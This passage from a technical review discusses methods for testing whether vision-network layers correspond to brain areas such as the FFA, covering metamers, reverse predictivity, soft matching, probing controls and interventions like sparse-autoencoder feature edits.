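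Researchers did run such a test on the images made for whole regions. Two participants viewed images made for V3, the FFA, the EBA, an object region called LO and a scene region called RSC. In each participant, four of the five regions responded most strongly to the images made for them. The advantage was statistically significant for the FFA in both participants, and for the EBA and RSC in only one. In a second experiment, the researchers used the average predictions for four people to make images, then showed those images to four other people. The advantage was significant for V3, the EBA and the FFA.

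For the FFA, this is better evidence than a held-out score because the images looked nothing like the film clips. A readout that depended entirely on a stand-in would probably have failed. In the opening example, the procedure would produce patches of skin, and the face voxel would not respond to them.

The test is coarse, since it only requires a region to respond more to its own images than to those made for other regions. Each image contains everything that raised the prediction, so the recordings do not show which part of it drove the FFA. The result supports the claim that Inception V3 carries information related to what drives the FFA, and that the readout can use this information on images other than natural film. It does not show whether any single feature of the network represents faces, or whether the network uses the information to label objects.

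### Images that a layer cannot tell apart

Metamers are another kind of test image. *MAME*, a study that searches for metamers with the help of human observers, defines them as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For a network layer, a metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces the same activations.

Metamers are valuable because they can separate a fault in the layer from a fault in the readout. Let xₐ and x_b be the layer's activations to two images. If they are equal, then for any weights w,

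xₐ · w = x_b · w

Every readout from this layer, linear or nonlinear, therefore makes the same prediction for both images. If a voxel reliably responds more to one of them, no choice of weights can fix the error, because the layer has discarded the difference that drives the voxel's response.

Suppose that the portrait and the forearm in the opening example have exactly the same skin texture. They are then metamers for the layer with only a texture feature, so the voxel's different responses to them prove that this layer lacks information that the voxel's response depends on. The layer that also has a weak face feature responds slightly differently to the two images, so they are not metamers for it. Metamers therefore show which layer lacks the information, whereas the balanced images produced poor predictions from both. In practice, researchers can match the activations only approximately,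 so they have to check that the remaining difference is too small for a readout to amplify.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used metamers to compare the invariances of artificial networks and biological systems, and found that they diverge. This directly challenges strong correspondence claims, because if a layer matched a brain area up to an invertible transformation, two images equivalent for one would be equivalent for the other.

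Two metamers that people can tell apart are a weaker challenge to a claim about one area, such as the FFA, unless somebody records from that area. Some part of the visual system must distinguish the two images, but the FFA could still respond equally to both.

Metamers also provide information about the network that doesn't depend on the brain. If two images produce identical activations in a layer that all information passes through, they also produce identical activations in every later layer and receive the same label. The later layers therefore cannot use any difference between the images to tell them apart.

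## Comparisons that ask which part of the network matches the brain

A claim that a layer corresponds to the FFA covers all of the layer's features, but a linear readout can predict the FFA's responses even if the FFA lacks many of those features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated features, one per unit, and the FFA's responses depend linearly on 50 of them. With enough images, the readout can predict the FFA perfectly by giving the other 950 features a weight of zero.

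### Predicting network units from brain activity

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) reverses the usual encoding model by using the responses of neurons in macaque IT to predict the activation of each network unit. Reverse predictivity is the share of the units' variance that these predictions explain. In the example above, the FFA could predict at most 50 of the 1,000 units, so the average reverse score would be at most 5%, even though the score in the usual direction is perfect.

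Muzellec and Kar found an asymmetry of this kind. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in IT responses often contained units that IT responses could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the two directions gave similar results. They conclude that the asymmetry reflects a real mismatch between networks and brains.

Predicting network layers from brain activity predates Muzellec and Kar, who added the study of what the brain fails to predict. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), which fits maps in both directions, credits Nonaka and colleagues (2021) with an earlier analysis of which brain area best predicts each network layer. The 2026 paper found that AlexNet's layers follow the order of the visual areas more clearly than those of ResNet or a vision transformer, which broadly agrees with the 2021 results.

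Some network units may seem unpredictable only because nobody recorded from the neurons that share their features. Researchers can read all of the thousands of units in a layer, but the recordings cover only a few hundred sites. Finding that two monkeys' neurons predict each other about equally well doesn't rule out this sampling problem. If researchers record from similar numbers of neurons in each monkey, exchanging the monkeys should make little difference, however many neurons the electrodes miss. The level of the scores is better evidence, because if one monkey's neurons predict another's much better than they predict network units, missing neurons cannot fully explain the units' low scores. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, which also uses both directions, lists the sampling of neurons as a possible limitation that needs more work.

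#### Shared units and behaviour

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts poorly "unique". They report that common units are relevant to behaviour and that the match generalises across species. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), their conference abstract on the link to behaviour, describes recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques that performed 45 tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks used 1,320 images, and 80 people also provided data.

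The researchers compared the 10% of units with the highest explained variance to the 10% with the lowest. The best-predicted units were better at predicting which images humans and macaques found easy or hard. Likewise, the neurons that other monkeys' IT predicted best were better at predicting human behaviour.

This supports the view that the common units carry information that primates use to recognise objects. It does not show that the network relies more on these units than on its unique ones. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because Mahner and colleagues found that model-specific dimensions shape a network's own similarities as much as universal ones do.

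The division into common and unique units also depends on how features are spread over units. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, f and g, and IT carries only f. If one unit carries f and the other g, IT explains 100% of the variance of the first unit and 0% of the second. If the units instead carry (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2, IT explains 50% of the variance of each. The layer contains the same information in both cases, but in the second it has neither common nor unique units. This sensitivity is useful for claims about a network's own units, since ridge regression in the usual direction gives the same result for both layers, but a layer without common units may still contain everything IT contains.

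According to the abstract of Muzellec's talk *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, increasing a network's capacity or its performance on a single task improved the usual encoding score but reduced the reverse score. Training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives could improve both. If this holds generally, the network with the best encoding score may have many features that the brain lacks.

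#### Raising the reverse score by reshaping a layer

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a layer's geometry affects the asymmetry. They trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images by matching altered versions of the same picture. In one layer, they assumed that the variance of the i-th principal component falls roughly as

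sᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

A larger α concentrates the variance in fewer components. The researchers added a training penalty that pushed α towards a chosen value without using brain data. They then compared the layer with the responses of 168 reliable IT sites to 3,200 images.

In the networks with the highest α, the reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. To summarise both directions, they used a measure that Muzellec and Kar introduced:

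B = 2FR / (F + R)

where F is the usual, forward score and R the reverse score. B rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in the forward score as modest, but their figures suggest otherwise. Solving the formula for F gives about 60% before the change and 33% after it. Rounding could bring the first figure down to about 45%, which would still be a large loss.

A higher reverse score therefore doesn't always mean that a network has learned more of what the brain represents. The layer's effective dimensionality fell as α rose, so there may have been less in the layer for brain responses to predict. If all 1,000 units in a layer were copies of one feature that IT carries, the reverse score would be 100%, even though the layer would lack nearly everything else that IT represents. Either score is informative about correspondence only if researchers report both.

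### Finding which brain dimensions a network recovers

Two networks may predict a brain area's responses equally well but capture different parts of them. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) developed recovery profiles to detect such differences.

They treat an area's response to an image as a point in a space with one axis per voxel. A direction in this space is a pattern across voxels, such as a rise in some voxels with a fall in others. For one area in one person, the method works as follows:

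1. Randomly split the repeated responses to the test images into two groups and average each group. Fit a linear map from one average to the other, limited to a few dimensions, and record the directions in which its predictions vary.
2. Repeat this in both directions with many random splits, and combine the results into a list of directions u₁, u₂ and so on. Each has a weight ωⱼ, which is larger if the direction reappears more consistently.
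3. Choose a source, either another person's brain or a network layer. Using separate training images, fit a map from the source to the area, and collect the directions in which its predictions vary as the columns of a matrix Q.
4. Calculate how far each reproducible direction lies within these predictions: cⱼ = ‖Qᵀuⱼ‖². This coverage is 1 if the direction lies completely within them and 0 if it is at right angles to them.
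5. Average the coverage of the first k directions, weighted by ωⱼ, for every k from 1 to 10. The ten averages form the recovery profile, and their mean summarises it.

Suppose a network is compared on three directions with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its coverage of them is 1, 0.5 and 0. The profile starts at 1, drops to (0.5 + 0.15)/0.8 = 0.81 and ends at 0.65, with a mean of 0.82. The fall shows that the network captures the most reproducible direction and misses weaker ones.

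Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to V1, V2, V3 and V4 in the eight NSD participants, using the 515 photographs that all of them saw three times. The first three directions held 88.6% of the total weight on average. Other people's brains covered 0.96 of the first direction and, on average, 0.87 of the first ten. They then compared four architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer), each in an ImageNet-trained version and a version with random weights.

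In 29 cases, the trained and random versions of an architecture had prediction accuracies within 0.01 of each other. Their accuracies differed by 0.0024 on average, but the mean of the profile was 0.149 higher for the trained versions. For comparison, the researchers looked at pairs of human brains that predicted a third brain about equally well. In 90 per cent of those pairs, the profile means differed by less than 0.035. The difference between the trained and random networks was larger than this in 23 of the 29 cases, and the trained network had the higher mean in 21 of them.

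A network trained on a million photographs and an untrained network can therefore have the same prediction accuracy. This is direct evidence against treating networks with equal scores as equally brain-like, at least in V1 to V4.

A network covers a direction if its predictions vary along it, even if the predicted values are wrong, so the profile does not show how accurate the predictions are. A map with more dimensions can also cover more, although the difference between trained and random networks remained when the researchers fixed the number of dimensions at two or three.

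Nakamura and colleagues do not say what the individual directions represent, because nearly equivalent fits can rotate them. The method therefore can't show, for example, that a random network misses curvature or colour. It requires repeated recordings and linear readouts, and the researchers have not validated it in higher areas such as the FFA. The 29 comparisons used only one set of random weights per architecture, but results differed much less across four sets than between trained and random networks. The researchers regard a high profile as evidence about one area, dataset and type of readout, not as evidence that a whole network is brain-like.

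### Using the mapping that brains need to match each other

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Yamins and colleagues propose to decide how much remixing a comparison should allow by comparing animals of the same species. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individuals as accurately as possible. A set is stricter than any larger set that contains it, so one-to-one pairings of neurons are stricter than linear maps. They then use this class to map a network onto a brain and the brain onto the network, as they would for two animals.

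A good transform should find the same area similar across individuals and different areas dissimilar. To measure this, they use

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different individuals, and b is the average dissimilarity between recordings of different areas. The invented figures in the table show how a mapping can be too strict as well as too flexible.

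| Mapping | Same area (a) | Different areas (b) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Suitable | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Too flexible | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The strict mapping makes everything look different, including the same area in two animals.

#### Simulated networks, mice and people

The researchers first simulated individuals with networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training images. Linear regression mapped the middle layers only moderately well from one network to another because of the activation function, which converts each unit's summed input into its output. The summed inputs were almost linearly related across networks.

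These networks used the softplus activation function, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a unit in one network always receives twice the input of its counterpart in another. When the counterpart's inputs are −2, 0 and 2, its outputs are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13, and the unit's outputs are 0.02, 0.69 and 4.02. The unit's output rises about 1.2 times as much as its counterpart's over the first interval and about 2.3 times as much over the second, so no straight line relates them. Thobani and colleagues therefore undo the activation function, apply a linear map and then reapply the function. This transform predicted other networks better than linear regression did and distinguished layers better. A seven-layer network used as the mapping was about as accurate as the transform but distinguished layers less well.

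An approximate version of this transform again improved on linear regression in recordings from 31 mice, but it brought no clear gain in the NSD. There, ridge regression was best both at predicting one person's responses from another's and at distinguishing brain areas. The researchers suggest that fMRI may be too coarse to show the effect of the activation function.

For human fMRI, then, the recommended mapping is the one most encoding studies already use. The main change is to apply it in both directions, which matters for comparing networks. When Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the brain from several networks, the networks scored almost the same. Predicting the networks from the brain clearly favoured topographic networks, whose training encourages units with similar responses to lie close together.

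#### The claim that accuracy and identification need not conflict

Thobani and colleagues found that their most accurate transforms were also the most specific. They conclude from this that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting brains accurately and identifying the right mechanism.

Avitan and Golan found that more flexible fits predicted human choices better but made it harder to recover the network that had generated simulated choices. This seems to contradict Thobani and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things. Thobani and colleagues' score measures whether a mapping can tell V1 from V4 across individuals, while Avitan and Golan tested whether a fit could tell one trained network from another. Brain areas may differ enough that a flexible mapping can still tell them apart, even if it hides the smaller differences between networks. Avitan and Golan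 also fitted in only one direction, so networks were not penalized for having extra features.

The claim is most convincing for the simulated networks, where the researchers knew the activation function and could compare their transform with a much more flexible one. With only 1,000 images per person, they could not make that comparison in humans. They also acknowledge that random starting weights may poorly imitate the differences between real brains.

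Even a good match in both directions would not settle which features a network's units represent, because ridge regression still permits rotations.

### Pairing units without remixing

Correspondence between single units and single neurons requires a comparison that forbids mixing. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed one that works when the two systems have different numbers of units. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation across images between unit i in the network and neuron j in the brain. The score is

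s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

P is a table of non-negative matching weights, with one row for each of the network's m units and one column for each of the n recorded neurons. Each row must sum to 1/m and each column to 1/n, so all units have equal total weight, and so do all neurons.

The soft-matching score falls when a layer mixes the brain's features across units or contains extra units. Suppose the brain has two uncorrelated neurons, f and h. If a layer has two units that match them exactly, the score is 1. If the layer instead contains the rotated units (f + h)/√2 and (f − h)/√2, the best pairing gives 0.71, although a linear readout would still predict both neurons perfectly. If the layer contains f, h and two units unrelated to either neuron, the score is 0.5.

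Mao and colleagues' search for the best feature for each voxel did not penalize unmatched features, and one feature could match several voxels. Khosla and Williams point out that scores of this type tend to make a network with many units look similar to everything, which is a serious problem for a comparison with about 147,000 features per network.

Using soft matching, Khosla and Williams found that the responses of individual units are reproducible above chance in deep layers of both artificial and biological networks. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ask whether such response preferences matter or are an arbitrary choice among rotations. Axes are privileged if different systems tend to arrive at the same ones. The conference abstract *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*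 gives a possible reason for this convergence. An activation function acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units before it changes what the layer can compute. Some sets of units may therefore suit a task better than others.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) builds on the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. It concludes that when networks have minimal solutions to hard tasks, good performance alone ensures that their single units match, so it matters little whether researchers use a loose or a strict comparison.

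The empirical results do not yet support this. In Thobani and colleagues' data, soft matching was the least accurate way to map one animal or person onto another, so even brains that solve the same tasks agree much less by this measure than after a linear transformation. Sparse sampling could explain part of this gap, since the electrodes are unlikely to record corresponding neurons in two animals, and an fMRI voxel combines the activity of a large number of neurons.

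*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* directly tested whether encoding models of the FFA depend on a network's face units. The researchers first identified network units that respond selectively to categories such as faces, and found that their responses lacked the stable profiles of category-selective brain regions. They then fitted some readouts for the FFA, EBA and PPA without these units, and others with only these units. They conclude that category-selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the three regions.

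A good FFA score therefore does not show that a network has face units, or that the score depends on them. The remaining units could still jointly carry information about faces, so the result is stronger evidence against claims about single units than against claims about what information the network represents.

### Patterns across brain areas

Researchers can compare one layer with many brain areas instead of restricting the mapping. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) argue that a layer that matches V1 should also relate to other areas as V1 does. For example, one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 clearly better than it predicts that person's high-level areas, so the layer should too.

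They call a layer's list of scores for all areas its alignment pattern. To test the pattern, they calculate the same list for human V1, using one person's V1 to predict every area in another person, and correlate the two lists. Suppose human V1 scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for V1, V2, V4 and a motion area. Layer A scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and layer B scores 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. Layer B predicts V1 better, but its pattern correlates with the human one at only 0.37, compared with 1.0 for layer A.

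The study compared 47 image and video networks with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. Very different networks scored similarly on a single brain area. With linear readouts, the best networks predicted most areas at least as well as another person's brain did. The researchers therefore based their main analysis on RSA, where scores were further from that limit.

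The human patterns were consistent from person to person. Every network's patterns were less similar to the human ones than people's were to one another. V-JEPA 2, a video network, had the highest overall scores but low pattern similarity for most areas. Requiring a network to do well on both measures greatly reduced the number of candidates for most areas.

This is a useful test of the layer maps that Yang and colleagues and others draw, because those maps show which layer predicts an area best but not how well the same layer predicts other areas. However, pattern similarity is only a correlation between lists of scores, so it ignores how steeply the scores fall. Scores of 1.00, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93 would agree perfectly with the human V1 pattern in the example, even though a layer with those scores predicts every area almost equally well. A low pattern similarity also does not show which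 features cause the mismatch.

*Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It compares fMRI responses with network features for the same images and reports that brains and networks converge in how representations change along cortical pathways, including one selective for biological and social content. Both findings can be true, because a network may process images in broadly the same order as the brain even if none of its layers exactly matches the pattern in a particular brain area.

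### Agreement on task decisions

All the measures so far include features whether or not they help with any task. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare only the information that separates two categories.

For a pair of categories such as cars and planes, the researchers reduce each system's responses to 25 principal components and find the weighted sum that best separates the categories. This sum, called the decision variable, measures how car-like or plane-like the system's response to each image is. They then correlate the two systems' decision variables across images of one category at a time, correct for noise, and average over all categories and pairs. Because each correlation stays within a category, two systems that both separate cars from planes get a high value only if the same cars are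 the most plane-like in both.

The researchers used the recordings from V4 and IT of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The two monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at 0.57, but the decision variables of 43 ImageNet-trained networks correlated with the monkeys' at only 0.29 on average. The networks agreed with one another about as well as the monkeys agreed with each other.

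Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet agreed less with the monkeys (correlation −0.70). Yamins and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in 2014, when networks that were better at recognition also predicted neural responses better. The negative correlation is also difficult to reconcile with the idea that better solutions to a hard task must converge. Neither adversarial training nor larger training collections closed the gap with the monkeys, although adversarial training made the networks much more similar to one another.

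Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer. The comparison used the layer just before each network's output, while encoding studies usually select the layer that best matches the brain area. The method also assumes that each system uses the best linear readout of its own categories. Qian and colleagues calculated those readouts from the recordings and activations, so they show what information in the representations is available for the decision, but not which of it the monkeys or the networks used.

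### Other brains as the standard

These comparisons need a reference value, and several use the agreement between brains. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* turns this into a general standard. A researcher chooses a measure of dissimilarity and applies it to every pair of individuals, then to the network paired with each individual. The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of values and the network's values are not systematically larger. The full version also requires the network's behaviour to pass.

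Each measure is a different test, so a network can pass with linear regression and fail with soft matching. The paper recommends the strictest mapping that suits the scientific question, citing the work on inter-animal transforms. It reports that the best models fall far below the agreement between animals in monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, but not in IT.

The main advantage of this proposal is that it gives a score a concrete meaning. A correlation of 0.5 may be excellent where two people's brains correlate at 0.5 and poor where they correlate at 0.9. The proposal also avoids the paper's objection to Malhotra and Bowers' background experiment, which is that the experiment counts features of the brain as faults in the networks.

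#### Small samples

The statistical rule makes it easy for a network to pass when there are few individuals. The widely used IT recordings come from two monkeys, so they provide at most two inter-animal values, one in each direction, and two values for the network. Even if both network values are worse than both inter-animal values, a rank test can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. The first condition would never fail at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the decision would depend on whether the network's average is larger. Requiring evidence that the difference is smaller than a limit set in advance would prevent networks from passing because of a lack of data.

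#### Noise in the reference brain

Noise in brain recordings can give a network an advantage in this comparison. Suppose two people have the same true responses, and half the variance in each recording is noise. Their recordings then correlate at 0.50. A noise-free network with the true responses would correlate with either recording at √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A network whose responses correlate at 0.71 with the true ones would correlate with either recording at 0.50, so it would appear to match the brain as well as another brain does, despite sharing only half of the true variance.

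The position paper requires a correction for noise in both systems, which removes this advantage in principle. Höfling and colleagues discuss another solution, using the average response of all the other participants as the reference. In the example, an average of nine people would correlate with the tenth at 0.67, so a network would need a correlation of 0.95 with the true responses to match it. They suggest that this higher reference may be the more meaningful target. But averaging also removes what is specific to each person, so the comparison no longer measures how much one brain resembles another.

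The result can also depend on the task used for the comparison. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) tested whether the responses predicted for a photograph were closer to one person's actual responses to it than to their responses to the other 514 photographs in the test. Predictions from the final layers of networks identified the right photograph up to 51% of the time with ridge regression, and up to 29% with a stricter mapping. Predictions from other people's brains identified it 82% of the time. These figures are not exactly comparable, because the brains were matched in a shared space while the networks were fitted separately to each person. Still, they suggest that networks can approach human agreement in average prediction and miss much of what distinguishes individual images.

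#### Whether resemblance to brains is the right goal

Where brains agree only weakly with each other, a network's reaching the same level of agreement with a brain may mean little. Höfling and colleagues point out that a network can be poorly aligned with a brain in many ways but strongly aligned in only a few, so two networks with the same low score may have little in common.

The standard is also meant for models of the brain, and people who interpret networks have a different goal. According to the position paper, the brain is not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence, and a network with superhuman abilities would usually not count as brain-like. Such a network could represent faces very precisely in a form that no brain uses. It would fail the test, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that it had no information about faces.

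## Interventions on the network itself

Only a change inside the network can directly test whether the network uses the information that a readout extracts. The comparisons described so far do not show this, because the network produces its labels without the readout, and its later layers may combine the same activations differently.

### Extractable and used information

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with the brain. In decoding, they train a classifier to tell from activity in a brain area which kind of image a person is viewing. If the classifier succeeds, they often conclude that the area represents the difference between the kinds of image. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. For them, a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role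 in the system because of that information, whereas successful decoding shows only that the information is there.

Their best evidence comes from brain areas with well-known functions. In human V1, the columns of neurons that prefer a particular edge angle are about 2 mm across, which should be too fine for an ordinary fMRI scan to resolve. Classifiers can still read the angle from V1 scans, and researchers disagree about why. The signal might come from slight unevenness in how voxels sample the columns, from a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or from activity at the edges of the striped images. In another experiment, classifiers for visual motion were 86% accurate in V1 but 65% accurate in V5, an area specialised for motion, so judging by accuracy alone would have identified the wrong area as the brain's motion centre.

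Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because a classifier will use any difference that a weighted sum can pick up, whether or not the brain uses it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* uses a simulation to make a related point about encoding models. The simulation recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, although the two systems represent numbers differently. The last binary digit, for example, is 1 whenever the last decimal digit is odd. If there is one feature for each possible last decimal digit, the binary digit can be recovered by adding the features for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

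A link to behaviour is further evidence that the brain uses the information, but it isn't conclusive. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, classifiers could read an object's shape category from early visual areas and from a later object region. In the later region, they succeeded only on trials where the person answered correctly, which suggests that the person's answers depended on that region. But information can also track behaviour because it correlates with the information that the brain uses. The same caution applies to Muzellec and Kar's finding that the network units best predicted by IT also predict behaviour.

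Interpretability researchers have proposed similar requirements for artificial networks. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use this information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A supposed face feature in a vision network might meet the third criterion if a face-shaped rock activates it and this error causes the network to describe the rock as a person.

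Unlike this proposal, *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not require misrepresentation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success on a particular task. It also objects to building the task into the criteria, since this makes claims about representation less general. A brain-encoding score does not show use or misrepresentation, and it is only indirect evidence of information about a specific property such as faces.

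#### The case for a weaker sense of representation

Many neuroscientists use a less demanding definition. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kriegeskorte and Kievit, who say that a population of neurons explicitly represents a property if a weighted sum of their activities can read it out. The reasoning is that a single downstream neuron could compute this sum, so the information is available for use in one step. The retina contains everything a person can see in an image, but a neuron could not use that information directly to recognise a face, so it is informative to say that a later area makes faces linearly readable.

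This defence is stronger for artificial networks than for brains. An fMRI classifier works with blurred voxel data, whereas a readout from a network layer receives exactly the activations that the next layer receives. For some purposes, it also doesn't matter whether the network uses the information. For example, if a company stores a network's activations and wants to know whether someone could identify people from them, it only matters what information can be read from the activations.

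But readable information can still be invisible to the rest of the network. Let V hold the weights through which the next layer receives its input. If the activations move by an amount δ along a direction d, the next layer's input changes by

δ · dV

If dV is zero, the change has no effect on the next layer. For example, suppose a layer has two units, a and b, and every unit in the next layer weights them equally. A researcher can read the difference a − b exactly, but the next layer receives only multiples of a + b. Unless other connections skip the next layer, the network cannot use the difference.

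The content claim can reasonably use the weaker sense of representation, but arguing for the claim in that sense does not justify conclusions about how the network produces its labels.

### Probing classifiers and their controls

Researchers who study language models have long used readouts of this kind, which they call probing classifiers or probes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a probe as a function g that maps a layer's activations to a property of the input:

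g: f_l(x) → ẑ

Here f_l(x) stands for the activations of layer l to input x, and ẑ is the predicted property, such as whether a word is a noun. Replacing the property with a voxel's response gives an encoding model. A probe's score depends on the network, the type of probe and the data used to train it, and a brain readout's score likewise depends on the network, the type of readout and the images used. Probes have one advantage, which is that they are trained on labels for the property of interest, while an FFA response may mix information about faces, bodies, attention and object position.

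*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption behind some probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. One influential study used probes on the layers of BERT, a language model. Surface features of text were recognisable in the earliest layers, grammar in later ones and meaning in the last. Researchers concluded that BERT processes language in the same order as older, hand-built software. This argument closely resembles the one that CLIP processes images in the order of the visual areas, and both have the same gap. The network may not use information in the layer where it is easiest to read.

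According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a common objection to probes is that correlations are easy to find. Researchers can respond with a control task, in which they give each word a random label, use the same label wherever the word appears, and train a second probe to predict these labels. If a grammar probe is 97% accurate and the control probe is 92% accurate, the grammar probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents grammar, because a probe of that kind can learn almost any assignment of labels to words.

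A matching control for a brain readout should not simply shuffle the responses among images. Such a readout would score near zero on held-out images, whatever the layer contains. The random responses have to recur across similar images, as the random labels recur with each word. The 40 or so clusters of NSD photographs make this possible, and a suitable control could work as follows:

1. Give each cluster a random response, and create an artificial voxel that responds to every photograph with the value for its cluster.
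2. Add noise until the artificial voxel has the same noise ceiling as the real one.
3. Fit and test a readout for the artificial voxel with the same layer, images and procedure.
4. Repeat this with many random assignments, and compare the scores with the real voxel's score.

Suppose the readout from layer 10 reaches 0.735 of the noise ceiling for the FFA and 0.70 on average for the artificial voxels. The layer can then predict almost any response that differs between clusters, so its FFA score is poor evidence of a particular connection with the FFA. The layer may still contain information about faces, since it separates the clusters well enough that it probably separates many kinds of object.

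### Removing a direction chosen with brain data

These controls improve the evidence about what a network represents, but evidence that the network uses this information requires an intervention. One example, from *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is changing the pattern that a probe reads as a black tile on square e4 of a game board. If the network uses this pattern to keep track of the board, its output should change accordingly.

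Brain data could help choose what to change. A test for the FFA might have five steps:

1. Fit a readout from layer 10 to the average FFA response, using one set of images. Divide the weights by their overall length to get a direction d of length 1.
2. Run new images through the network. In layer 10, replace each image's value along d with the average value, and leave everything at right angles to d unchanged.
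3. Pass the changed activations through the remaining layers and record the output.
4. Repeat the procedure with many random directions, moving the activations by the same distance each time.
5. Fit a new readout to the changed activations, to check whether any information about the FFA response remains.

If x holds the activations to one image and m holds the average activations, the main change and the random control are

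x′ = x − [(x − m) · d] d

x″ = x − [(x − m) · d] r

where r is a random direction of length 1. Both changes move the activations by the same distance. After the first, the original readout predicts the same FFA response for every image, because nothing varies along d any more.

The random control is necessary because any sufficiently large change may disturb a network, but it is incomplete. In a layer with hundreds of units, activations usually vary little along a random direction, and later layers may respond weakly or erratically to a change in that direction. Directions from readouts of the artificial voxels would make a fairer comparison, since the layer's activations also vary along them in response to photographs. However, the variance along a direction does not measure its importance, as Lampinen and colleagues showed in small networks.

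The fifth step is needed because a layer can carry the same information in several places. Suppose one unit carries a face signal f and another carries f + g, where g is an unrelated signal of equal variance. An unpenalised readout for a voxel that follows f uses only the first unit. Removing the readout's direction leaves the second unit unchanged, and a new readout from that unit would still correlate with f at 0.71. If the network's labels stayed the same after the removal, the network might have switched to the second unit.

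The output measured must also be one that should depend on faces. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, point out that ImageNet has categories for 120 dog breeds but none for humans, so a network trained on it could represent human faces without needing them for most of its labels. For CLIP, a better output would be how well photographs of people match captions that mention people.

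| Effect of removing the FFA direction | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The output for people changes much more than with either kind of control direction | The network relies on something along this direction |
| The output changes about as much as with directions for artificial voxels | The effect is not specific to the FFA |
| The output hardly changes, and a new readout still predicts the FFA | The test is inconclusive |
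| The output hardly changes, and a new readout fails | The network does not need the removed linear information for this output |

Even the first result would not show that the direction represents faces, since it might represent skin texture or body shape. Researchers could find a second direction using labelled pictures in which faces vary independently of these properties, then compare the effects of removing each direction. If removing the second has a larger and more specific effect on the output for faces, the brain data were a worse way to find the face information. If removing the FFA direction has an effect that removing the second does not, the brain data have added something new.

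### Editing sparse-autoencoder features

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, show how such an intervention works when the features come from the network itself. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP transformer, and another on the same layer of DINOv2. To edit a feature, they:

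1. convert the layer's activations x into feature values and reconstruct the activations from them
2. record the reconstruction error, which is the part of x that the features fail to capture
3. change the value of one feature
4. reconstruct the activations from the changed values
5. add the recorded error back
6. compare the output before and after the edit.

Adding the error back ensures that the autoencoder's imperfections do not affect the comparison. If the edit changes feature j from zⱼ to zⱼ′, the new activations are

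x′ = x + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ) dⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction that the autoencoder has learned for the feature. The edit therefore moves the activations along a single direction and changes nothing else in the layer. Training keeps every dⱼ at length 1, so the size of the edit is simply the change in the feature's value, and an equal-sized random edit would be easy to add.

In the main example, a classifier for 200 bird species correctly labelled a photograph of a blue jay. The researchers selected the bird's wing and found a feature that was most active for blue feathers in other images. When they suppressed the feature, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing a yellow-feather feature changed one label from tropical kingbird to grey kingbird, and suppressing a black-necklace feature changed another from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks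 the necklace.

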